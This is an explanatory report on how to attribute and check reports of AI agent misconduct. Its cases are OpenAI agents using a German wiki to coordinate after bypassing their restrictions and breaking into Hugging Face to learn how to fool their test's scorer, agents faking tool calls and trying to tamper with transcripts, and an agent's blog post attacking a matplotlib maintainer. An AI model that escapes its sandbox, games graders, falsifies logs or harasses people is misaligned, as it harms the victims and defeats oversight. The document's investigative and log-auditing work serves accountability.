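The agents posted under more than 3,700 names, about half of which suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Anyone can type such a name, and someone trying to frame OpenAI would choose names like these. The agents also impersonated the wiki's moderators, so a name is weak evidence of who was posting.

About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). An internet address is harder to fake than a name, because the website has to send its replies to that address. But OpenAI is only one of Azure's many customers, and an impostor could rent a server there for a few dollars. Microsoft, unlike the public, could identify the customer.

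Visits from addresses on OpenAI's network in San Francisco first appeared in the wiki's logs on 21 June, with browsing patterns like a person's. On 26 June, 33 addresses that the researchers linked to OpenAI visited. An impostor would have needed access to the company's network to fake this. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that the researchers also found traffic from ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's service for fetching web pages. That traffic is much weaker evidence, because any ChatGPT customer can ask the chatbot to open a page.

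Even the office visits prove only that people at OpenAI knew about the wiki. A security team might well visit a site where thousands of strangers were signing as "OpenAIResearcher".

The agents had edited on 26 of the previous 30 days. They stopped on 22 June, the day after the first visit, and returned only on 1 and 2 July. If they had stopped on a random day in the following month, the chance of it being the day after the visit would have been about one in 30. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had probably intervened.

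There are other explanations. A test may have finished on schedule while staff were looking at its results. The wiki also publishes its visitors' addresses, so an impostor could have seen OpenAI arrive and stopped on purpose.

The agents' tasks came in sets, usually of five questions. In one set, the agents had 15 minutes and 44 seconds for the first question, then waited 43 and a half minutes, then had as little as 65 seconds for a later one. AI companies use this kind of exercise to train and test models, but an impostor could have invented the questions and had a language model write thousands of posts about them, or another developer could have been running a similar test. OpenAI could have settled the matter by comparing the questions with its own.

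The posts are better evidence that their authors were agents of some kind. An ordinary spam program repeats its advertisement, but these authors pooled partial answers, noticed that a moderator was deleting pages, and made backups.

The table gives a rough judgement of how far each item supports the four claims in a report.

| Evidence | The edits happened | An AI agent made them | The agent was OpenAI's | It went against its instructions |
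|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit history | Strong | Moderate, because of the speed | None | None |
| Names | None | Weak | Weak | None |
| Azure addresses | None | Weak | Weak | None |
| Visits from OpenAI's network | None | None | Moderate | None |
| Halt after the visits | None | Weak | Moderate | Weak |
| Tasks and messages | None | Strong | Weak, unless OpenAI recognises the questions | Moderate |

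One person could have faked the names, addresses and tasks together, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. The visits are separate evidence because that person would not have controlled them. The dates also count heavily against a hoax. The edits on DseWiki began on 24 May, well before the Hugging Face breach made rogue agents front-page news. A hoaxer would also have had to write thousands of messages on a nearly abandoned site and then tell nobody for three months. Before OpenAI said the agents were its own, it was already reasonable to think they very probably were.

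Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. This evidence did not depend on the wiki's logs, but readers could not check it.

### What the researchers could not see

Von Arx and colleagues call their account a best guess based on partial information. Most importantly, they could read what the agents posted but not the reasoning the models generated before posting, which OpenAI holds. They think this reasoning would probably reveal much more about the agents' motives and strategy. They also did not know whether the task was part of training or testing, and the wiki had not kept some short edits that the moderator deleted.

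These gaps matter most for the claim that the agents disobeyed. A technical block on writing to the web suggests that OpenAI did not want them to write there, but it is not an instruction forbidding it. Von Arx told Reuters it seemed "extremely unlikely that OpenAI wanted them to do this", which is a sensible inference rather than an observation. OpenAI later accepted the main point by classifying the episode as misalignment, but this did not show outsiders the wording of the instructions.

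The purpose of the task matters too. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) described the task as probably a test of hacking ability, but the posts were about looking up facts, such as facts about cashiers with master's degrees. A developer might argue that it had invited some rule-breaking by running a hacking test, but it could hardly argue this about a test of factual research.

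### The search for more sites

Volunteers began finding other websites with similar messages within hours of the report. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and repeated phrases. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a Discord group that traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

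Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* compares findings that six sets of investigators shared or published. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed sites. Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer, found at least 10, and Von Arx's group considered 23 credible. These counts can't be added together because most investigators found the same core set of wikis, text-storage sites and link shorteners. Reuters could not verify every site, but everyone it spoke to put the total above 10.

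Most of the activity researchers found was small in scale. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that agents made close to 30 edits between May and July to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had set up. On some text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa.

The volunteers mainly looked for identical strings of text, matching usernames and the same obscure questions. Such a match links one website to another, but not to a company. Once OpenAI accepted responsibility for DseWiki, a site with the same long string from the same week probably involved the same group of agents. A site with only a few machine-like posts had no such connection. Axios reported that the volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company, and that much of the activity lacked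 independent confirmation.

From 4 September anyone could download the agents' messages and paste them into another wiki, so a match is useful only if the other site has a trustworthy record of the text from before then. Even an earlier match is not conclusive, because DseWiki was public and another developer's agent could have copied text from it.

A search for phrases from OpenAI's agents will also miss another company's agents if they used different phrases, so the results cannot show that only OpenAI's agents were doing this.

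The affected sites' records may identify the wrong person. DeGraff found that the agents had used other people's exposed access keys to collect public data from an FBI crime statistics site. A log that identifies visitors by key would have listed the keys' owners as the visitors. An administrator who relied on it might have accused someone whose only mistake was leaving a key exposed.

OpenAI could have resolved many of these uncertainties. It told Reuters that it was reviewing agent activity more broadly and had not found anything else as severe or extensive as the Hugging Face breach, but it did not directly address how many sites its agents had used. It said it was still notifying parties affected in less significant ways. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said the company had not contacted him. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of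 agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes a later disclosure under OpenAI's reporting framework, which included agents that uploaded files to public websites.

### Telling agents from people on Moltbook

The opposite mistake is to attribute a person's actions to an agent. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Its agents soon appeared to be founding a religion and declaring hostility to humanity, and the posts made news around the world.

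A post from an agent's account on Moltbook was poor evidence that an agent had written it. Security researchers at Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, and the news site 404 Media found that people could post as any agent. RMIT's *The Repost #09* (2026) cites the researcher Esteban Ponce de León, who says the "attribution chain" breaks when a person tells an agent what to do and readers take the result for the agent's own idea.

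Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used timing to try to separate posts that agents made on their own from posts that their owners prompted. Many agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. A person can prompt an agent at any moment, so an agent left to itself should post more regularly than one whose owner prompts it.

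Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean:

CoV = s / m.

If an account's gaps are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, the mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.8, so the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 0.2. If the gaps are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the mean is still 4 hours but the CoV is 1.5. Li classed accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

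The data covered 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents over 14 days. Only 9,838 accounts, about 18%, had the five posts needed for the calculation.

| CoV | Li's reading | Share of classified accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

Li also traced six viral themes to the first accounts that posted about them. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four showed signs of human involvement, one came from the platform's design and one was mixed. This is a good reason to distrust the news stories, although six themes are a small sample.

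Li was able to test the method when Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after a security breach. The site reset every agent's login, so each owner had to reconnect by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with a baseline of 36.9%. Li takes this as confirmation that people were closely involved with the irregular accounts. It does show that their owners were paying attention, but an attentive owner may reconnect an agent promptly and then leave it alone.

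The threshold for autonomy is also strict. Suppose an agent wakes on schedule and posts with probability q each time. The number of wake-ups from one post to the next has a mean of 1/q and a standard deviation of √(1 − q)/q, so

CoV = √(1 − q).

An agent scores below 0.5 only if it posts on more than three quarters of its wake-ups. One that posts on half of them scores about 0.71 and falls in the unclear group, even if nobody has intervened for a week. With only four gaps to measure, some of these agents could also score above 1 by chance.

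The shutdown could distort the scores. An agent with ten four-hour gaps and one 48-hour gap has a CoV of about 1.7, well into the human-influenced range. Unless the calculation excludes that gap, a regular agent could fail the test because the website was down.

Regular timing does not rule out a human author either, because a person can write a manifesto and have the agent post it at the next wake-up. Li found no significant association between the timing results and promotional language or other signs of human involvement in the posts (P = 0.20), and concludes that timing and content capture different kinds of influence. That may be right, but the content then offers no support for the timing results, and the method depends heavily on the shutdown test.

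Timing is more useful for assessing groups than individual complaints. It can cast doubt on the idea that thousands of agents spontaneously invented a religion, but it can't establish who decided on a particular post.

### Did the agent act on its own?

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts in Python, complained about a single blog post. He had rejected a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun under the project's rules on AI contributions. The post then appeared under the agent's name, accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. Shambaugh wrote that an agent of unknown ownership had autonomously published an attack on him.

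Anyone could read the blog post, so nobody had to take Shambaugh's word that it existed. It was harder to show that an agent had written it, and whose agent it was. The agent ran on OpenClaw, which people can install on their own machines, so there was no single company to ask for a record of the session. Shambaugh could see the account's public activity but not what its owner had typed privately.

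The operator came forward anonymously later that month. They described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software, and said they had neither told it to attack Shambaugh nor read the post before it went up. They had switched between models from several providers, so none of those companies could see everything the agent was doing. They also shared the agent's personality file, which contained instructions to hold strong opinions and not back down.

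This account is plausible, and Shambaugh thought the agent had most likely acted without direction. But an operator who had ordered the attack would have reason to tell the same story. Admitting to loose supervision is embarrassing, which makes the operator somewhat more credible, but admitting to harassing a volunteer would be more embarrassing. The personality file is better evidence than the denial, although the operator chose what to release.

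The file also shows that "acted on its own" can mean two things. Perhaps nobody asked for this post, but somebody told an agent to be stubborn, gave it a blog and left it unsupervised. A report should separate the two claims. Showing that no person ordered the act requires the full record of messages between operator and agent, whereas showing that the operator's general instructions made it likely requires only the file. Shambaugh had a good case for the second claim even if the first stayed uncertain. Leitner made a similar point about the German wiki when he said that responsibility lay with the people and organisations behind the machine.

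Knowing who operates an agent tells investigators whom to ask for its records. When an agent called TomWikiAssist was banned from Wikipedia, Gizmodo reported that its operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial firm Covexent. Jacobs said he had deployed it because important material was missing from Wikipedia, which explains the agent's general task but not each edit.

One Wikipedia editor also tried a piece of text designed to stop any agent running on Anthropic's Claude, but it did not work. That failure is poor evidence about which model the agent used, because the text might not have stopped a Claude agent either.

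### Identifiers and signed requests

Much of this investigation would be unnecessary if agents carried reliable identification. The simplest form is an identifier, a code that an agent attaches to what it does. With a code for each session, DseWiki's moderator could have identified the session in a report, as OpenAI's customers can with a conversation ID, and the code wouldn't have revealed any customer's name. But an agent can copy or invent a code as easily as a username, so the recipient needs a way to verify it.

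Digital signatures provide one. A scheme called Web Bot Auth, which engineers have been developing through the Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that sets internet standards, applies a 2024 standard for signing web requests to automated visitors. It works like this:

1. The company running the agent creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
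2. The agent's software uses the private key to sign parts of each request, including the name of the website it is contacting and an expiry time. The request also says where to find the public key.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks mathematically that the matching private key produced the signature.
4. The website rejects the signature if it has expired or if the signed parts do not match the request.

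Without the private key, an impostor cannot produce a valid signature. A reporter who saved a signed request could therefore pass it to a stranger, who could check it without trusting the reporter. Ordinary log lines cannot be checked this way, because anyone can type them.

A signature identifies only the holder of the key, who may not be the operator. It doesn't show what the operator asked for, and if it covers only the website's name and the time, it doesn't show which page the agent changed. Many websites don't record signatures in their ordinary logs, and a company may replace its public key, so the site's owner would have to save both the signature and the key when the agent visits.

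Large companies adopted signing first. OpenAI started signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025, and Amazon added signing to a browser that it rents to people who build agents. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, checks signatures for its customers, so a small site that uses it doesn't have to write the software. Companies that want their agents to shop or book travel have a good reason to sign, because websites may block unsigned agents as suspicious bots. But if websites use signatures to turn agents away, operators will have a reason to stop signing.

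A missing signature is almost no evidence of whether a visitor is an agent. Suppose 5% of agents' requests carry a signature and no spam program's do. Then 95% of agents' requests and all of spam programs' requests are unsigned, so a missing signature raises the odds that the visitor is a spam program rather than an agent by a factor of only about 1.05. Someone running an open model at home has no obligation to sign, and a person editing a wiki by hand would not sign either.

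A missing signature does not clear a company that normally signs its agents' requests. The company might sign requests from the product it sells but not from agents in an internal test. An agent that has bypassed its restrictions may also be using a connection that its developer never set up for signing. OpenAI was already signing some of its agents' requests the year before the wiki incident, but the researchers still had to work from usernames, cloud addresses and the dates of office visits.

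## Checking a report against logs

A log is a time-stamped record of what a system did. When an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the software running the agent may log the command, a cloud company may log the connection, and the customer's server may log the deletion. If two of these logs record the same event, and neither owner could have written to the other's log, the report no longer depends on the reporter's word.

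### Which records exist and who holds them

Ezell and colleagues divide the information an investigator needs into three groups: activity logs, which cover all of an agent's inputs and outputs; documents about the system, including the changes made in each version; and information about the agent's tools. The table lists the records that matter most for checking a report.

| Record | Who usually holds it | How long it lasts | What it tests best |
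|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and standing instructions | The developer, the operator or the company selling the tool | 30 days by default at Anthropic in 2025 | Whether the agent went against its instructions |
| The model's written reasoning | The developer | Set by the developer | Whether the agent misunderstood an instruction or disregarded it |
| Tool calls and their results | Whoever runs the agent's software | Set by the operator or the tool's seller | Whether an agent gave the command |
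| Network traffic | The cloud or network company | Set by that company | Whose machine sent the request |
| The affected party's server log | The affected party | Until the owner or the software deletes it | Whether the event happened, and when |

In 2025 Anthropic kept records for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers arrange to have nothing stored by default. An outside reporter rarely knows which rule applies, so they have good reason to report quickly.

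Outside researchers exposed the German wiki edits by OpenAI's agents 64 days after the last edit. OpenAI confirmed the episode, so it evidently still had some records. A company that deleted all its records after 30 days could have truthfully replied that it had nothing to check.

Some facts may not appear in an agent's activity log. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent operating a browser, whose log may consist of screenshots that don't show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session. They also want developers to record the state of a tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it. If an agent buys 12 kettles, an investigator needs to know whether the user had already put 11 of them in the cart.

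### Matching a report to a log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Three systems keep separate logs. The agent's software records what the agent did, a mail gateway records what left the firm, and an authorisation server records what a person approved.

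Suppose somebody reports that in March the agent emailed documents to outsiders without the approval that the firm's policy requires. A checker could take these steps:

1. Write down exactly what the report claims and which records would settle it, before reading any of them. A checker who reads the logs first may adjust the claim to fit.
2. Convert every time to the same time zone, and find the event in a log that the agent's software did not write.
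3. Look in the agent's log for the same account doing the same thing at about the same time.
4. Find the instructions and permissions that applied at that moment.
5. Mark each part of the report as confirmed, contradicted or not found.

The time of an email is a poor way to match a report to a log entry when the agent is busy, because it might send 50 emails in a minute. The checker should also compare the recipient and the attachment. In Zhao's case, the gateway calculates a hash of each attachment, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.

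| Email | What the logs contain | Was it sent without the required approval? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Approval at 10:02:11, the agent's entry at 10:02:14 and delivery at 10:02:15, all with the same recipient and file | Contradicted |
| 6 March | The agent's entry and the delivery, but no approval in the server's complete log | Confirmed |
| A third email | The agent's entry, but the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Not found |
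| A fourth email | Delivery from the agent's account, but no entry in the agent's log and no approval | Not found, because a person may have used the same account |

The agent's log for 6 March shows that somebody clicked "confirm" in the chat window under a user's name. The firm's policy requires an approval on the server, so sending the email broke the policy, but the user may well have wanted to send it.

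One external email sent without approval is enough to refute the firm's statement that a person approves every one. To support the statement, the firm would need evidence that it had recorded every external email and that each had an approval. An outside reporter therefore has an easier task than the firm, because the reporter has to document only one event.

### When "not found" counts against a report

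A failed search is evidence against a report only if the event would probably have left an entry in the records searched. Let c be the probability that a real event of this kind would turn up in the search. If the report is true, the search fails with probability 1 − c. If the report is false, the search always fails, assuming nobody mistakes an unrelated entry for a match. A failed search therefore favours the sceptic by a factor of

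1 / (1 − c).

If c is 99%, the factor is 100, and the report is hard to believe unless other evidence for it is very strong. If c is 50%, the factor is only 2. If the company has deleted the logs, c is zero and the factor is 1, so the search doesn't affect the report's credibility.

Several ordinary mistakes can make c much smaller than the company believes. An employee may search the wrong account, or forget that the reporter's server runs on German time. The company may search its customers' sessions even though the agent was part of an internal test. The agent may have acted through a connection that nobody was logging. A company that replies "we found nothing" should therefore say which systems, accounts and dates it searched.

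If log entries are numbered, a checker can tell when one is missing, such as when a log has entries 411 and 413 but no 412. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording what groups of agents do, numbers entries separately for each kind of activity, such as tool calls and messages between agents. This exposes missing entries on any channel the system monitors, but not actions taken through other channels.

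### Two companies investigating the same break-in

The Hugging Face intrusion is the best-documented case of a victim and a developer matching their records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) described more than 17,000 recorded events. The company had good evidence that agents had broken in, but it did not know whose agents they were or which model had powered them.

| Date in July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
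|---|---|---|
| 8 | | Agents in a cybersecurity test reach the public internet |
| 9 | First reconstructed action, at 02:28 UTC | |
| 11–13 | Last reconstructed action at 14:14 UTC on the 13th | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 | Discloses the attack | |
| 17 | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | | A monitoring tool raises an alert about activity inside OpenAI |
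| 20 | Recognises details from OpenAI's investigation | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files |
| 21 | | Announces that its models were responsible |

The OpenAI column follows OpenAI's later technical report. The two columns start on different days because OpenAI could see its agents before they did anything that Hugging Face could trace. The accounts also differ in small ways. For example, Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates OpenAI's enquiry as a customer to 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI does.

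The link emerged on 20 July. OpenAI's staff had found credentials for Hugging Face's services in files that the agents had stored with an outside company, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account in its own investigation.

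The matching credentials were weaker evidence than the server name and the storage account. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. OpenAI concluded from this match only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. An unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use either the server or the storage account. Hugging Face had published none of these details on 16 July, so OpenAI's staff could not have copied them from the disclosure.

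Other reporters could use the same test. The administrator of a damaged wiki might give a developer the time and the internet address but withhold the name of the page that the agent changed. If the developer finds that name in its records, the match is hard to dismiss as a coincidence. Withholding details may slow the search, so the administrator should withhold only one.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were involved, five days after the disclosure. As with the fake Russian troll account, the developer settled the question, but this time its answer went against its own interest and the victim's records supported it.

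OpenAI could have connected its agents to the attack sooner. On 27 June an alert led its staff to unexpected activity by agents in the same kind of test, and the on-call staff said the run did not need to stop. On 5 July staff found that someone or something had gained administrator access to an internal service, and they took the service offline. The tests resumed on 7 July. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the evidence against its own agents was already in its systems. If someone had asked an employee that day whether OpenAI was involved, the employee could truthfully have answered that the company knew of no connection.

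### How Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions

Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction of the attack on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions in roughly 6,280 groups. Most of the detail came from logs on an outside machine the agents had been using. Hugging Face's staff recovered some of those logs while stopping the attack, then compared them with their own systems' logs.

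The total includes only the actions that the company could recover, so the true number may be higher. It is also a poor measure of damage. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face said that most of the actions failed. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test they were taking.

Hugging Face first tried to read the logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials private. It finished in hours what it said would usually take days. A small company with the same logs might have neither the computers nor the staff to do this.

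The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* can be roughly checked against OpenAI's records. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions. Outside investigators who later studied OpenAI's records found that messages among the agents also peaked that day. The two counts measure different things, but they come from different companies' systems, so their agreement supports the general outline of the timeline.

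Hugging Face's logs showed less about why the agents did it. The company inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's first statement gave the same explanation. The outside investigators read the agents' reasoning and concluded that many already thought their tasks were impossible, and that most mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

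### Six days at OpenAI

Those investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026) is unusually open about what they could and couldn't see.

| They had | They did not have |
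|---|---|
| About 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, with the full written reasoning | Direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they had to request each set of data |
| More than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged | The ability to question the main model involved |
| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Exact times for most individual actions |
| Free use of another OpenAI model for the analysis | Permission to assess the company's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes |

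The prompts were far better evidence than Hugging Face's logs of whether the agents had disobeyed. Each prompt contained an instruction to use only one specified approach and a warning that any other would fail the test. The agents discussed this rule at length and acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

OpenAI chose what to hand over, so the investigators had to find out what was missing. On the first visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and on the third visit OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts selected by a simpler, broader search. The investigators then took 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

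If the transcripts are 90% complete, failing to find a particular message in them is about 10 times as likely if the message was never sent as if it was. That assumes the gaps are random, which may be wrong. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and at least 96 transcripts contain tool calls that an agent had faked. All the fakes METR found were obvious, small-scale tests, but a skilful fake would have been harder to find.

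In METR's earlier list of 44 incidents, no agent had effectively erased evidence from the logs. METR found no successful erasure here either, but it did find false entries. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. On a plain reading, that conflicts with METR's finding, though OpenAI may have meant attempts during training or a different set of logs.

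Another weakness was that the investigators relied heavily on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, because many were millions of tokens (word fragments) long. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents made errors that took some time to catch, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR could not rule out that the analysis agents had sometimes been deliberately misleading.

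OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the basic scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, and METR paraphrased others. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR states that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, but readers cannot verify this.

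METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its main findings. The admission makes METR more credible, but it also shows a problem with investigations that a company can decline to repeat.

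### How a tamper-evident log works

A reader might reasonably ask whether a company changed its log after receiving a complaint. A hash chain can answer that. Each entry carries a hash that the software calculates from the new entry and the hash before it:

h(t) = H(h(t − 1), entry).

H is the hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a different text with the same code. The example here uses a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. For the first entry, the previous hash is zero.

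| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Copied 120 files | 7 × 0 + 120 = 120 | 120 |
| Deleted 45 files | 7 × 120 + 45 = 885 | 885 |
| Sent 1 email | 7 × 885 + 1 = 6,196 | 196 |

Suppose the company publishes the last hash, 196. A week later, an employee changes the second entry to "Deleted 5 files". Its hash becomes 845, and the third entry's hash becomes 916 (7 × 845 + 1 = 5,916). The employee can recalculate the whole chain to make it look consistent, but it now ends in 916, so anyone who kept the published 196 can tell that the log has changed.

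If the company had published nothing, the employee's tampering would have gone undetected. The employee could also have deleted the third entry, leaving a valid chain that ended in 885. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents used in genetic design, therefore recommends storing the latest hash and the number of entries separately from the log. If the company is under suspicion, they must be stored outside its control. Entries written since the last published hash are still unprotected.

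A hash chain protects only what the software wrote. If the agent deleted 45 files and its software recorded "Deleted 5 files", the chain will preserve the false entry. It will also preserve a log that omits the deletion. The signed web requests that some agents send have a similar limit, since a valid signature on one request doesn't show whether the agent sent others that nobody recorded.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software running a coding agent keep a false record in 28 runs. In half of them, the software left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs.

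The problem can also arise when no one means to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the program refused them and recorded neither the calls nor the refusal. Dai and colleagues found that refusals were missing, for this or one other reason, from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model, although those records looked complete.

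Careful reading did not help much in detecting tampering. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and asked AI models and people whether anyone had tampered with them. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the untouched ones. The human readers, voting in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the untouched ones.

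A second log worked much better. Dai and colleagues used a program outside the agent software's control to record what passed between that software and the model. They then checked each log for events missing from the other. In one test, with all the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

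### When the developer holds the evidence

The developer often holds the records that could damage it most. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, so it held the prompts, the reasoning and the tool calls. The victim's logs were the main check on OpenAI's account.

Logs are easier to check when the developer and operator are different organisations. The operator's software logs what the agent did, and the developer may have its own copy of what the model received and sent. In one of Dai and colleagues' experiments, the model provider's stored copy matched the independent log exactly. A customer who suspects that a tool has left something out of its record could ask the developer to compare that record with its own copy.

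Monitoring can also miss activity, in which case there may be no alert for an investigator to follow up.

A model's written reasoning is another incomplete record. Ezell and colleagues cite evidence that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. Reasoning that describes a forbidden act, as the OpenAI agents' did, is therefore much stronger evidence of wrongdoing than reasoning that doesn't mention one is of compliance.

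Privacy is a good reason to withhold a log, since prompts can contain medical details, passwords and business secrets. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted version in the incident report and giving investigators the rest. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, builds its hash chain from fingerprints of private content rather than the content itself, so the operator can later erase the content and still show that a particular decision took place.

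Most outside reporters don't need to see the log. The wiki's administrator needs to know whether the developer found a matching session, which records it searched, and whether it has stopped the agent. The developer can answer all three questions without revealing a customer's name or prompt.

### Preserving the evidence and letting others see it

GovAI recommends a duty to preserve specified records. This seems the most urgent remedy, because no later investigation can recover a deleted log. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act has a more general requirement that high-risk AI systems allow automatic logging. According to Zhao, a July 2026 amendment delayed this duty until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular complaint, and many coding agents will fall outside the high-risk category.

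Keeping all logs for years would be expensive and would create a large store of private conversations that someone could steal. Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for a limited period, extending it when an investigation requires, and keeping logs longer from the start if the agent can make purchases or do other risky things. A plausible report from an outsider should also be enough for the developer to stop deleting matching records. Saving one afternoon's sessions costs little, and the developer can decide later whether to believe the report.

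Independent investigators are more useful for serious cases. METR corrected the explanation of the agents' motives and found faked entries. But OpenAI invited the investigators, set the scope and approved the text. If the law required an investigation after an incident of a certain severity, investigators would have less reason to soften their findings in order to be invited back. They might also get less help. The METR team found the nine researchers forthcoming, but a company that sees an investigator as an opponent may route every question through its lawyers.

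Investigators also need secure access to the evidence. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators work on the developer's premises or through a special connection to the model, with technical support and the version that was running during the incident. Investigators could then repeat an agent's task without taking away the model or customers' data. OpenAI locked down the main model after the Hugging Face attack, which was a sensible safety measure but prevented METR from questioning it. It would be better to keep a copy under strict controls and let an approved investigator run it in isolation.

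For everyday complaints, a second log is likely to help more than a visiting team. Zhao recommends routing important actions through a gateway outside the agent's control and naming in advance who keeps the gateway's log. The operator could then routinely compare the two logs. The gateway should record only what a checker needs, such as the time, account, action and recipient, because a second full copy of every conversation would add to the privacy risk.

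## How much weight to give a reporter of unknown reliability

Searching logs takes staff time, and for many complaints no log survives. The recipient of a report therefore often has to decide how much to believe a stranger before checking anything, or after an inconclusive check. Probability theory gives the recipient a way to make the guesses behind that decision explicit, so that people who disagree can see which guess they disagree about.

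### One report

Suppose a customer's files vanish after an AI agent worked in the same folder overnight. Based on earlier cases, the company's starting estimate, called the prior, is a 20% chance that the agent deleted them. The other likely causes are a synchronisation fault and the customer's own mistake. Then one of the customer's colleagues reports seeing the agent delete the folder.

The strength of the report is its likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier the report is if the event happened than if it did not:

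likelihood ratio = P(report, if it happened) / P(report, if it did not).

If the colleague would make this report 60% of the time when the agent was responsible and 10% of the time when it was not, the ratio is 6.

The arithmetic is easiest with odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying the old odds by the ratio gives the new odds, 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, which is a probability of 60% (1.5 / 2.5).

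If a second colleague saw the deletion independently and reports it with the same ratio, the odds rise to 9 (1.5 × 6), a probability of 90%. But if the second colleague only heard the story from the first, they would repeat it whether or not it was true, so their report has a ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 60%. Most real pairs of reports fall between these cases, which is why 1,000 linked reviews can carry as little information as 20 independent ones.

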